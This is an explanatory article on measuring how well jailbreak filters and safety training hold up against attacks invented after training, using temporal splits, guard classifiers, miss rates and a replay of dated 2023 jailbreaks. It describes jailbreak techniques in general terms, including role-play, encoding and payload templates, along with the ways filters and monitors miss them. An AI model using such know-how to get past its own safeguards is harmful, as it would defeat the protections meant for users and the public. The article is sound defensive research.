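# Testing language models on jailbreaks invented after their training

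## Jailbreaks, safety training and the dates that matter

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to do something its safety training or filters should prevent. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as for help with making a weapon. Other people (some malicious, many curious, some paid to look) search for wordings that get the help anyway. When a wording that works becomes known, the developer trains the model against it, and people look for new ones.

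It is unclear how much lasting protection this cycle provides. A model that refuses last year's jailbreaks may have become harder to trick in general, or it may only have become good at spotting those jailbreaks. A temporal holdout is the most direct way to test whether resistance learned from earlier attacks carries over to ones invented later. It is a test set that contains only attacks that first appeared after a stated date in the tested system's history.

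Defences have improved by at least one measure, the expert effort needed to break them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests, in every system they examined. But of two leading systems released six months apart, the later one took about 40 times as much expert effort to break when the requests concerned biological misuse. This comparison doesn't show how the later system would fare against techniques invented after its developer built the defences.

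### Technique, instance and payload

A technique is a reusable way of attacking a model, such as asking it to play a character who follows no rules. An instance is one prompt that uses the technique, and the payload is the harmful request in that prompt. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) treats a malicious prompt as an "exploit" joined to a payload. One of its sources, JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them in 2023, included prompts with a blank where users could insert their own payload.

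Separating a harmful request from its disguise makes it possible to measure how much the disguise increases unsafe responses. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then wrapped in known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. For requests about violent crime, it rose from 1.56% to 16.67%.

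Three of the larger models gave *fewer* unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may have failed to interpret the disguised request, or they may have detected the disguise and refused regardless of the content. Maple and colleagues point out that a developer can train a model to do the latter, so that it rejects even a harmless request if it is disguised in a suspicious way. Such a model would score very well on familiar techniques, but its score would be a poor guide to how it handles an unfamiliar one.

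A "new attack" can be an old technique with a new payload, a reworded instance of an old technique, or a technique that nobody had used before. The first is barely new, the second is only slightly newer, and the third is the harder case.

### How training and filters try to stop attacks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes the usual order of training. The model first learns from a very large body of text, in a stage called pretraining. Post-training, which includes safety training, then turns it into an assistant that behaves as its developer wants.

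Safety training against jailbreaks relies on attacks that somebody already knows how to write. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and disguised each one in several familiar ways, including role-play and burying the request in a long list of innocent ones. It kept only the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on how readily the model refused to begin with. Training on these pairs pushes the model to treat the disguised request as it already treats the plain one. The hope is that the model will learn something more general than the particular disguises in the set.

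A guard classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs, and the developer can update it without retraining the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of them, one for user inputs and one for model outputs, both trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. When a new kind of threat appears, the developer can revise the rules and generate new examples.

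Attackers found ways past that design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attribute part of the weakness to the output filter checking answers without the question, so an answer in veiled language could look harmless. Their replacement checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it. To save computation, a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more compute. Because the redesign was a response to techniques that had already beaten its predecessor, a test on those same techniques would overstate its robustness.

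Because filters are separate from the model, the same model can be released with different protections. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights (the numbers set during training), but Fable 5 adds classifiers that block requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Vetted partners get Mythos 5 with the relevant classifiers lifted. Anthropic also lists other safeguards, including access controls and monitoring after the fact. A test result therefore applies to a model together with its safeguards, and changing any part of that combination can change the result.

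Retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks, as Piet and colleagues observe. A separate classifier can be kept much more up to date.

### Counting the failures

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful content. The judge is the person or model that decides which attempts succeeded. For a filter, the false negative rate is the share of jailbreaks it misses, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags.

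Suppose a system receives 200 jailbreaks and 10,000 harmless messages. Its filter stops 190 jailbreaks and misses 10, so the false negative rate is 10/200, or 5%. It also stops 10 harmless messages, so the false positive rate is 10/10,000, or 0.1%. The 10 missed jailbreaks reach the model, which refuses six and answers four, so the attack success rate for the whole system is 4/200, or 2%. With the filter off, all 200 jailbreaks reach the model. If it answers 60 of them, the attack success rate for the model alone is 60/200, or 30%.

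Those figures of 5%, 2% and 30% describe the same attacks on the same day, and all three are correct. Comparing an old system with a new one means little unless both figures measure the same thing.

The false negative rate also depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. If the filter in the example were made stricter, it might miss only four jailbreaks instead of 10 but stop 100 harmless messages instead of 10, even though its ability to tell the two apart hadn't changed. A false negative rate is therefore informative only alongside a fixed false positive rate. Operators care a great deal about false alarms because most of their users are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues report that their filters refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier generation, a rate that had limited the earlier filters' practical use.

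The automated judge that Maple and colleagues used labeled 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe, so small differences in attack success rate may be unreliable.

### Which date counts as "after training"?

A language model has no single birthday. At least five dates matter:

- the end of its pretraining data
- the end of its safety-training data
- its release
- any later update to the model
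- any later update to its filters

Pretraining data matters because the public web contains discussions of jailbreaks, and often the jailbreaks themselves. A technique may therefore appear in a model's pretraining data even if the model was never trained to refuse it. Safety-training data, which can extend months past the pretraining data, contains the attacks the model was trained to refuse.

Take an invented system, and a technique that somebody first posts on 20 May.

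| Date | Event | The technique of 20 May is |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Pretraining data ends | newer |
| 30 April | Safety-training data ends | newer |
| 15 June | Release | older |
| 10 July | Developer retrains the filter on recent attacks | older |
| 1 September | Developer gives the model further safety training | older |

A tester who runs the technique against this system in August can truthfully say that the technique came after the model's training. But it also came before the system's release, and the filter may have been trained on it in July. If the attack fails, the model may have resisted a technique that was new to it, or the filter may have blocked the attack because it had been trained on the technique. The tester cannot tell which without running the model and the filter separately. By September the model may also have been trained on the technique, though the product's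 name has probably not changed.

These dates can follow one another quickly in real systems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives a training data cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June. Within two days of release, the company had changed how one of the safeguards behaved. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon reported a way round the model's cybersecurity safeguards, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access. When the model returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

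The 99% figure is useful for judging protection against that technique, but it doesn't measure resistance to unseen attacks, because the developer trained the classifier specifically to stop that technique. Someone who tested "Fable 5" on 10 June and again on 2 July would have tested two different systems with the same name.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a data cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September. A technique from April is therefore newer than Fable 5's data but older than the cutoff for its successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic also revised the filters, which produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's filters did at launch.

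A model's training data can also be newer than its published cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page gives a training data cutoff of May 2026 for a model released on 24 July, but Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model says that some of the data dates from as late as July. The summary also says that the training material as a whole includes prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. It is not known whether any of the late data concerned jailbreaks, but a tester who relied on the May date could easily mistake a June attack for an unseen one. Providers may also train a model on new data after release, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* tells them to revise their public summaries when this makes them out of date.

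### Four ways to hold attacks back

To test how well a defence works against unfamiliar attacks, researchers have to keep some attacks out of its training. Which attacks they choose affects the result.

In a retrospective split, the researcher divides known attacks into a training set and a test set, either at random or by type. For example, *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) held out harmful requests for the test but used a fixed set of attack templates. After training, the attack success rate against one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 62.6% to zero. Because the templates were fixed, this is strong evidence about how the training handles new harmful requests but weak evidence about how it handles new attack techniques.

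A type-held-out split is a stricter kind of retrospective split that keeps whole techniques out of training. The defence is then tested on techniques it was not trained on, though the researcher who designed it may know them well.

In a replayed date split, the researcher takes an archive of dated attacks that was complete before the study began, trains on the early part and tests on the later part. Piet and colleagues did this with jailbreaks and harmless queries from February to December 2023. The test attacks were newer than the training attacks, but the researchers could look at all of the test attacks while designing the study.

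In a prospective test, the tester fixes the system, the rule for including attacks and the scoring method before the attacks exist. This comes closest to the position of a developer on release day, who has to choose a defence without knowing what people will try next.

Adding attacks after a defence is finished does not by itself make a test prospective, because the attacks may already have existed. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) studies defences that decode disguised requests to image-reading models and screen them again. It fixed the relevant part of its defence on 31 May 2026 and added four more attacks on 16 July. The paper accurately describes this split as temporal, but it took all four attacks from the existing research literature.

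## What a split by date measures that other splits do not

All four designs produce a failure rate on attacks that the defence did not train on, which papers often call performance on "unseen" attacks. But the designs estimate different quantities, and a defence can do very well on one and badly on another.

### Four failure rates

For a filter *f* and an attack *a*, let miss(*f*, *a*) equal 1 if the attack gets past the filter and 0 if the filter stops it. A failure rate is the average of miss(*f*, *a*) over a population of attacks, and each design uses a different population.

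| Design | What the failure rate estimates |
|---|---|
| Random split | Failure on further instances of familiar techniques |
| Type-held-out split | Failure on a past technique that the experimenter chose |
| Replayed date split | Failure on later attacks that people aimed at other systems |
| Prospective test | Failure on later attacks that people aim at this system |

Random, type-held-out and replayed splits use the same test attacks whichever filter the researcher tests. In a prospective test, the attacks depend on the filter, because people write them to get past it. A replay therefore averages miss(*f*, *a*) over *Q*, the later part of an archive, while a prospective test averages it over *Q*<sub>*f*</sub>, a population of attacks that depends on *f*. A developer about to release a system wants to know the average over *Q*<sub>*f*</sub> and has to guess it from the other three kinds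 of split.

### Leakage through shared ancestry and pretraining

Many jailbreaks are edited copies of other jailbreaks. A random split puts some copies in the training set and others in the test set, so a filter can score well by recognising jailbreaks that resemble those it was trained on.

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, measured how much the choice of split can change a classifier's accuracy. Prompt injection, a close relative of jailbreaking, uses an instruction typed by a user or planted in a document to try to override what the developer told the model to do. Akhi wrote 5,441 synthetic prompts in 16 categories and trained the same kind of classifier on two splits. Accuracy was 100% on a random split, but 75.5% when Akhi kept three attack types out of training (encoded text, instructions cut into pieces, and attacks in other languages). Labelling every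 prompt in that second test as malicious would have scored 66.0%.

Overlap between the training and test prompts explains at least part of the perfect score. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt.

Akhi's prompts came from templates, which makes overlap especially likely, but the problem also occurs in datasets that other people assembled. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained classifiers to detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity. One classifier scored 0.997 on new samples from the same datasets, where 1 means ranking every malicious prompt above every harmless one. That score was more than eight percentage points higher than its score on a dataset withheld entirely from training. Samples from one dataset share quirks unrelated to malice, and a classifier can learn those instead.

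Withholding a whole technique removes the near-copies, but the technique may still be in the model's pretraining data. A replay has the same weakness if the model is newer than the archive. Someone testing a 2026 model on "later" jailbreaks from 2023 can keep them out of the safety training but probably not the pretraining data. Only an attack invented after the developer gathered the data is certain to be absent from it.

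### Hindsight in choosing what to withhold

The researcher who designs a type-held-out split already knows every technique in the collection, and the result depends heavily on which ones they choose for the test. In a repeated set of runs, Akhi's classifier caught 88.1% of the attacks that cut an instruction into pieces but only 18.2% of the encoded ones. It would have looked fairly robust if only the cut-up instructions had been withheld, and useless if only the encoded attacks had been.

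These techniques were also not new to everyone. Akhi ran a public classifier, ProtectAI v2, on the same test without retraining it. It scored 93.6% and caught all 300 encoded attacks, most likely because its training data had covered such attacks. ProtectAI released it in 2024, two years before Akhi's paper. So the 75.5% figure measures the effect of leaving out techniques that other developers already knew how to handle. That is useful, but a type-held-out test cannot include a technique that nobody has thought of yet.

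Researchers can remove some of the hindsight by committing to their analysis early, which prevents them from adjusting a detector to the answers but doesn't make the attacks any newer. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) fixed the protocol for one of its checks before computing any results on jailbreaks from unfamiliar sources, and did not retune the detector afterwards. The detector caught 41.4% of them, with an uncertainty range of 28.2% to 58.9%, and raised false alarms in 10 of 2,425 cases where nothing had changed. The paper notes that this was not a preregistered study or a second population of jailbreaks, since the examples came from the same stored pool as before.

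In a replayed date split, the date each technique appeared determines whether it is held out for testing. This is an improvement over having the evaluator choose, but later knowledge can still influence smaller decisions. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of systems that detect break-ins from records of computer activity, did not use its final test period to train the model, choose which saved version to use, or set the alarm threshold. It also left in the training data some programs that were only later found to have taken part in an attack. Removing them would have required knowledge that nobody had at the time, even though it would have looked like good practice.

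### Attackers who respond to the defence

A replay still omits one part of a prospective test, which is the attackers' response to the model being tested. *Trident (2026)*, a paper on malware detection, cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools and revise the code until none of the tools detects it. People who write jailbreaks can do much the same with any public chatbot.

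Nobody revised the attacks in an old archive to get past the filter now being tested, so replaying them probably makes the filter look more effective than it is, especially if it works differently from the filters attackers faced at the time. However, people tend to share jailbreaks that worked, so an archive may contain fewer weak attempts than live traffic does, which would make the filter look less effective. The size of either effect is hard to estimate without a prospective test, and even a prospective test covers only the attacks that people reveal.

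### What retrospective splits do better

A prospective test is more realistic, but the tester doesn't control which attacks arrive or how many. The results also come after release, when a weakness may already have done harm. A type-held-out split takes only a few extra training runs and can be finished before anyone uses the system.

Sample size is a particular problem for new techniques. Suppose a tester collects 20 instances of a new technique and the filter misses two. The estimated miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. With 2,000 attempts, which a retrospective collection can often supply, 200 misses would give the same estimate with an interval of roughly 9% to 11%.

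Retrospective splits are also much better for finding causes, because the researcher can change one thing at a time. Akhi varied the amount of training data and the size of the model, and neither made a consistent difference. Adding 24 examples of two withheld types raised accuracy on the remaining test prompts from 66.7% to 96.5%. A developer who patched a filter in live use would see accuracy recover but could not as easily tell why.

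The same experiment showed a side effect that counting blocked attacks would not have revealed. On a separate set of prompts with unfamiliar structures, the 24 examples raised detection of encoded attacks from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the share of *harmless* encoded prompts that the classifier let through fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. The classifier had seen no harmless uses of encoding in training, so it had learned to treat encoding itself as an attack.

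### When old attacks become more popular

A date split also has a weakness, because it combines the invention of new attacks with changes in the use of old ones. In the following hypothetical example, a filter's ability to stop each of three techniques stays the same, but attackers change which ones they use.

| Technique | Miss rate | Earlier share of attacks | Later share of attacks | Earlier contribution | Later contribution |
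|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 60% | 10% | 0.6 points | 0.1 points |
| B | 5% | 30% | 20% | 1.5 points | 1.0 point |
| C | 40% | 10% | 70% | 4.0 points | 28.0 points |
| Overall | | 100% | 100% | **6.1%** | **29.1%** |

The overall miss rate rises nearly fivefold with no new technique, because the filter was always bad at catching technique C and attackers now use it more often. A researcher who reported only the totals might wrongly conclude that the filter cannot handle new techniques. The developer needs to train the filter on more examples of C, which are already available, rather than find a defence that generalises better.

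Now suppose somebody invents technique D, which the filter misses 80% of the time. D makes up 20% of later attacks, and A, B and C divide the rest in the same 10:20:70 proportions as before. The overall miss rate is 0.8 × 29.1% + 0.2 × 80%, or 39.3%, which is 33.2 points above the starting rate.

How much of that rise comes from invention depends on the order of the calculation. If the shares of the old techniques change first and D arrives second, the changed shares add 23.0 points and D adds 10.2. If D arrives first, it adds 14.8 points and the changed shares add 18.4. Both calculations are correct, so it is safest to report the miss rate and share of each technique in each period and let readers do the calculation themselves.

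*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a general method for separating the part of a performance drop that comes from a changed mix of inputs from the part that comes from changed error on a given kind of input. It compares errors while holding a common mix of inputs fixed. For jailbreaks, changed error would include an old technique whose instances have changed until the filter no longer detects them. A new technique has no earlier error rate to compare with, so its errors need to be counted separately.

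For example, in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) trained a simple classifier on the first six months of an Android malware dataset covering 2014 to 2018. For each later month, they trained a second classifier that also had half of that month's data. When the second classifier performed much better than the first, they looked for the malware families that the first was missing.

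Two families accounted for most of what looked like a steady decline. Dnotua was absent from the first six months and began to appear in large numbers around month 31. Airpush was present from the start but changed over time. A classifier trained only on early Airpush samples caught 51% of the later ones. The same test on another family, Revmob, caught 100%, so age alone did not explain the missed samples. Adding Dnotua samples to the training data removed much of the decline but not all of it. The analysis covered only the five largest of 177 families, so it may have overlooked smaller ones.

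Even a full table of shares can mislead if the way of collecting attacks has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example from a model that predicts which customers will leave a service. A standard method for estimating performance on changed data was accurate when the mix of customers had changed, but its error was much larger when the apparent change came from a fault in joining data tables. Nobody could tell from the observed data alone which had happened. Likewise, a rise in one type of jailbreak in an archive may mean that attackers have adopted it, or just that the archive has added a website where it was already common.

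### The precedent in malware research

Malware researchers ran into these problems years before anyone tested chatbots. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and Jordaney (2018) asked why published Android malware detectors had F1 scores of up to 0.99 when malware was plainly not a solved problem. F1 combines precision (*P*, the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (*R*, the share of malicious apps that the detector flags) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

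Their answer was that the usual tests were unrealistic. Most studies used cross-validation, which cuts the data into random parts and lets each part serve in turn as the test set. This is likely to put at least one sample of every malware family into training, whereas in real use new families keep appearing. *TESSERACT* lays down three rules:

1. Every app in the training set must be older than every app in the test set.
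2. Within each test period, the malicious and harmless apps must come from the same stretch of time.
3. The proportion of malware in the test set must match the proportion in the real world, which the researchers put at about 10% for Android.

The second rule stops a detector from learning to tell old apps from new ones instead of malicious from harmless. A jailbreak filter could make the same mistake if its harmful prompts came from 2023 and its harmless ones from 2026, perhaps by learning the names of the models people were using. A difference in source can cause as much trouble as a difference in date. In *Breaking Out from the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained a detector called Drebin on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from other markets. It scored 0.90 on a test set split between markets in the same way, but 0.08 when they swapped the markets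 in the test set.

The third rule matters because F1 depends on how common malware is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 80 of them and 18 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.81. If 900 are malicious, it flags 720 of them and two harmless ones, and the same detector's F1 rises to 0.89. Accuracy also depends on this proportion, and Akhi's test set was 66% malicious, far above what an ordinary application would receive. A miss rate at a fixed false positive rate doesn't depend on the proportion, which is another reason to prefer it.

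To sum up a detector's performance over time, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed a measure called area under time, or AUT. The tester divides the test period into *N* equal slots, such as months, and computes a score *s* for each. AUT is the average height of the line that joins those scores:

AUT = [(*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>)/2 + (*s*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>3</sub>)/2 + … + (*s*<sub>*N*−1</sub> + *s*<sub>*N*</sub>)/2] / (*N* − 1)

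If a detector scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5 in four successive months, the averages for each pair of neighbouring months are 0.75, 0.55 and 0.45. Their sum is 1.75, which divided by three gives an AUT of 0.58. A detector that never made a mistake would have an AUT of 1.

Reversing the order of the four scores gives the same 0.58, though one detector would be getting worse and the other better. So AUT is useful for comparing two detectors over the same period, but it can't replace the monthly figures.

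Scores fell a long way when researchers trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, used 259,230 apps, with those from 2014 for training and those from 2015 to 2018 for testing. Under random cross-validation, Drebin had an F1 of 0.85 and a neural network called DeepDrebin had 0.84. Over the four later years, their AUTs were 0.50 and 0.49. Drebin's AUT for each separate year was 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39, so most of the decline came in the first two years.

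The length of the test also affected which detector seemed better. DeepDrebin held up slightly better than Drebin over the first two years, in line with the earlier study's finding that deep learning resisted decay, but the advantage disappeared over four years.

Results can also vary between datasets that follow all three rules. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues compared two such Android datasets covering the same years, and five detectors consistently did better on one than on the other. The datasets differed in where the apps came from, how they were dated and how many antivirus programs had to flag an app before it counted as malware.

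The choice of cutoff also affected the results, which Chow and colleagues call "temporal luck". On one dataset, a detector called MalScan had an AUT of 0.42 when it was trained on apps from 2015 and tested on apps from 2016. When it was trained on apps from 2017 and tested on apps from 2018, its AUT was 0.83. They recommend moving the cutoff forward several times and reporting both the average and the spread, which for MalScan were 0.56 and 0.16. A jailbreak study with a single cutoff can't measure this spread. The archive that Piet and colleagues replayed covers less than a year, which limits how many cutoffs can be tested on it.

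### Later attacks are not always new attacks

Android malware had years to change, and the test periods contained families that the detectors were not trained on. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) separates the effect of time from the effect of new families in an experiment on network attacks. Zaro trained four detectors on network traffic records containing six families of attack, and set each detector's threshold to give about 1% false alarms. Zaro then compared a random split with a date split, which put the earliest 70% of each family in training and the latest 30% in the test. In further runs, Zaro withheld each family in turn.

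| Detector | Random split | Date split, same families | Whole family withheld | Date split and family withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.5% | 76.2% | 69.6% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 96.2% | 25.8% | 18.2% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | not run | 22.8% | not run |

Detection rates fell by less than four percentage points when the data was split by date within known families, and by between 24 and 77 points when a family was withheld.

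This comparison is weaker evidence about time than it may appear, because all the traffic was recorded within five days, which gave attackers no chance to adapt. Even so, the false alarm rate on the later harmless traffic rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. The comparison does show that a test split strictly by date can still be easy if every attack after the cutoff belongs to a family from before it. Anyone who splits jailbreaks by date should therefore report how many of the later attacks use techniques that are absent from the training period.

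Detection rates also varied widely around the average for withheld families. All four detectors caught every flood attack launched from many machines (DDoS) without training on that family, plausibly because they had trained on a similar one. When the withheld family was password guessing, the random forest caught 57%, XGBoost caught 4% and the two neural networks caught almost nothing. Results could also change with the random sample used for training. The random forest caught more than 80% of port scans (probes for open connections) in two runs and about a quarter of them in the other three. A single prospective test on one new technique might give a similarly unstable result.

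Zaro had planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones. Even under the strongest alterations of realistic size, the detectors caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of them. The random forest and XGBoost tied at 99.7%, yet the random forest caught nearly twice as large a share of the withheld families as XGBoost did. Zaro ran three of the detectors on a second dataset and found the same gap, though it was smaller for the random forest and XGBoost. If jailbreaks behave similarly, a filter could do very well on months of reworded old attacks and still miss most instances of a new technique.

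## Replaying ten months of dated jailbreaks against detectors

Zaro's network traffic covered only five days, but Piet and colleagues replayed jailbreaks from ten months, long enough for the popular ones to change. They trained a guard classifier on the first month and tested it on the other nine. The classifier reads only the prompt and classifies it before the chatbot answers.

### Building the archive

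Jailbreaks with known dates are scarce. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, notes that most security benchmarks have no usable dates, and no way of splitting the data can make up for that. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, the website where people voted on jailbreaks. The researchers collected 188 old copies of the site from the Internet Archive, each showing the votes at that moment. They dropped jailbreaks that needed several messages or had no blank for a payload, which left 76 distinct exploits.

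They dated each exploit to its peak day, when it received the most net votes (votes for minus votes against), and ignored its earlier history. This date shows when an exploit became popular, which may be well after somebody invented it. Also, nobody watching the site that day could have known it was the peak.

Votes are not the same as use, so the researchers simulated use by drawing ten prompts for each day. Each draw had an even chance of representing a novice, who picks an exploit in proportion to its net votes, or an experienced user, who picks one in proportion to how fast its votes are growing. If *v* is an exploit's net votes and *g* is its growth, with negative values counted as zero, the chance of drawing exploit *i* is:

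*P*(*i*) = ½ × *v*<sub>*i*</sub> / (sum of all *v*) + ½ × *g*<sub>*i*</sub> / (sum of all *g*)

Here is an invented day with three exploits:

| Exploit | Net votes | Votes gained per day | Novice's choice | Experienced user's choice | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0 | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| B | 300 | 5 | 30% | 25% | 27.5% |
| C | 100 | 15 | 10% | 75% | 42.5% |

Exploit C has the fewest votes but appears most often because it is gaining votes fastest. The even split between novices and experienced users is an assumption, and a different split would give a different history of attacks.

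About 900 more jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection of dated prompts from Reddit, Discord and two other sites. Its labels were too unreliable to use directly, so the researchers started with the 2,674 distinct prompts labeled as jailbreaks, checked most of them by hand and kept about a third. Many of the discarded prompts were long role-play stories that worked for only one purpose.

Most of the jailbreaks had no payload, so the researchers gave each of these a different harmful request. This stops a detector from scoring well by memorising a few common requests. The harmless queries come from the same months of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers read the 1,200 WildChat prompts that had led a test model to give a harmful response, and found 54 more jailbreaks.

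### How a fixed detector aged

The detector was a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% in the last month. Its confidence that jailbreaks were jailbreaks fell gradually.

Piet and colleagues also give several other figures, which are easy to confuse because they use different false alarm rates and periods:

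| Method | False alarm rate | Attacks counted | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed detector | 0.1% | All months after the first | 4.2% |
| Fixed detector | 0.1% | Last month | 5.5% |
| Fixed detector | 1% | All months after the first | 2.0% |
| Fixed detector | 1% | Last month | 2.5% |
| Detector retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.1% | All months after the first | 0.3% |
| Detector retrained weekly on its own labels | 1% | All months after the first | 0.2% |
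| PromptGuard, a public detector from Meta | 1% | Whole archive | 13.1% |
| Active monitoring | 1% | Whole archive, only jailbreaks that drew a harmful response | 4.1% |
| Active monitoring | 1% | Whole archive, all attempts | 18.5% |

The often-quoted rise in the fixed detector's miss rate, from 0.2% to 5.5%, compares the start with the last month, while the drop from about 4% to 0.3% with retraining is averaged over nine months. Allowing ten times as many false alarms would have cut the fixed detector's misses in the last month by more than half.

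The last-month figure also rests on few examples. If the archive's prompts were spread evenly, one month would contain about 390 jailbreaks, and 5.5% of those is about 21. A single exploit that made up one in 20 samples could account for nearly all of them. The same month would contain about 2,000 harmless queries, so a 0.1% false alarm rate allows only about two false alarms.

The researchers repeated the main comparison ten times with different random seeds. The fixed detector caught 95.8% of later jailbreaks, plus or minus two percentage points. That margin covers random variation in training but doesn't account for chance in which exploits people posted in 2023. The researchers ran the other experiments, including the last-month comparison, only once.

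In live use, an operator also has to choose the detector's threshold before seeing the traffic. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested how well thresholds carry over to new prompts for detectors that inspect a model's internal activity. They set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on a curated set of harmless instructions. On prompts from real users, one detector's false-alarm rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it was protecting. The replay is more realistic on this point because its WildChat queries came from real users, but another service's users might ask for different things.

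### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Retraining every week would normally require people to label each week's prompts. Piet and colleagues instead tried self-training, with human labels for only the first month. At the end of each week after that, the current detector labelled the week's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. The researchers then retrained it on all the data so far, treating those labels as correct.

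A detector can improve by training on its own predictions if most of them are right. Suppose a new exploit appears 100 times in a week and the detector catches 90 of them. The next version trains on 90 correct labels and ten wrong ones, and will probably catch nearly every later instance. If the detector had caught only ten, the next version would train on 90 examples of the exploit labelled as harmless, which would teach it to let the exploit through.

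In the main test, self-training worked as well as retraining with human labels. Both caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false alarm rate. In other conditions, human labels mattered a lot. The following shares of jailbreaks caught are all at a 1% false alarm rate:

| Detector and starting data | No retraining | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, first month | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
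| Llama 3B, first week only | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| TinyLlama, a smaller model, first month | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3B with only a final layer trained, first month | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

With only a week of starting data, the self-trained detector could not reach a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, weekly self-training caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.5% without retraining. Monthly retraining caught 95.6%, and retraining every two months gave no benefit. When the detector began with a full month of data, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining in the last month of the archive.

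The researchers also tried to save computation by retraining the detector only on the half of the prompts it was least sure about. The retrained detector caught 97.8% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than with no retraining. These prompts are the most informative, but the detector is also most likely to label them wrongly.

So self-training can replace human labels when the first detector is already very good and attacks change slowly. An operator can't easily check how slowly attacks are changing without labelling some new prompts.

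### Active monitoring

Self-training fails if the detector misses most instances of a new technique, so Piet and colleagues built a second method that doesn't rely on recognising the wording. Active monitoring tests whether a suspicious prompt still works as a jailbreak when it carries a different payload:

1. An automated moderation tool checks the chatbot's response. If the response looks harmless, the process stops.
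2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, separates the prompt into a reusable template and a payload. It did this correctly in 95% of test cases.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the template, one at a time, and sends each result to Mistral-7B, a small model that refuses those requests when they are not disguised.
4. The moderation tool checks the ten responses and records what kind of harm each contains. If they contain at least five different kinds, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

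Each of the ten requests asks for a different kind of harm, so a template gets a high count only if it gets Mistral to comply with many of them. This helps to separate universal jailbreaks from other prompts that drew a harmful response. If Mistral refuses all ten, the count is zero. If it ignores them and keeps answering the original request, all ten responses contain the same kind of harm, so the count is one.

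At a 1% false alarm rate, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful response and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. The first figure is more relevant to the purpose of monitoring, because failed attempts did no harm. However, some of the missed attempts used effective exploits with payloads too mild to produce a clearly harmful response. False alarms often came from innocent prompts with sensitive words, or from harmful requests that Mistral answered without a jailbreak.

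Active monitoring can't prevent the first successful use of a jailbreak, since it starts with a harmful response. It also takes a lot of computation, because each suspicious prompt needs ten further responses. The researchers suggest using it mainly to alert human analysts. Of the jailbreaks that the retrained detector missed, 57% had drawn a harmful response, and active monitoring caught three-quarters of those.

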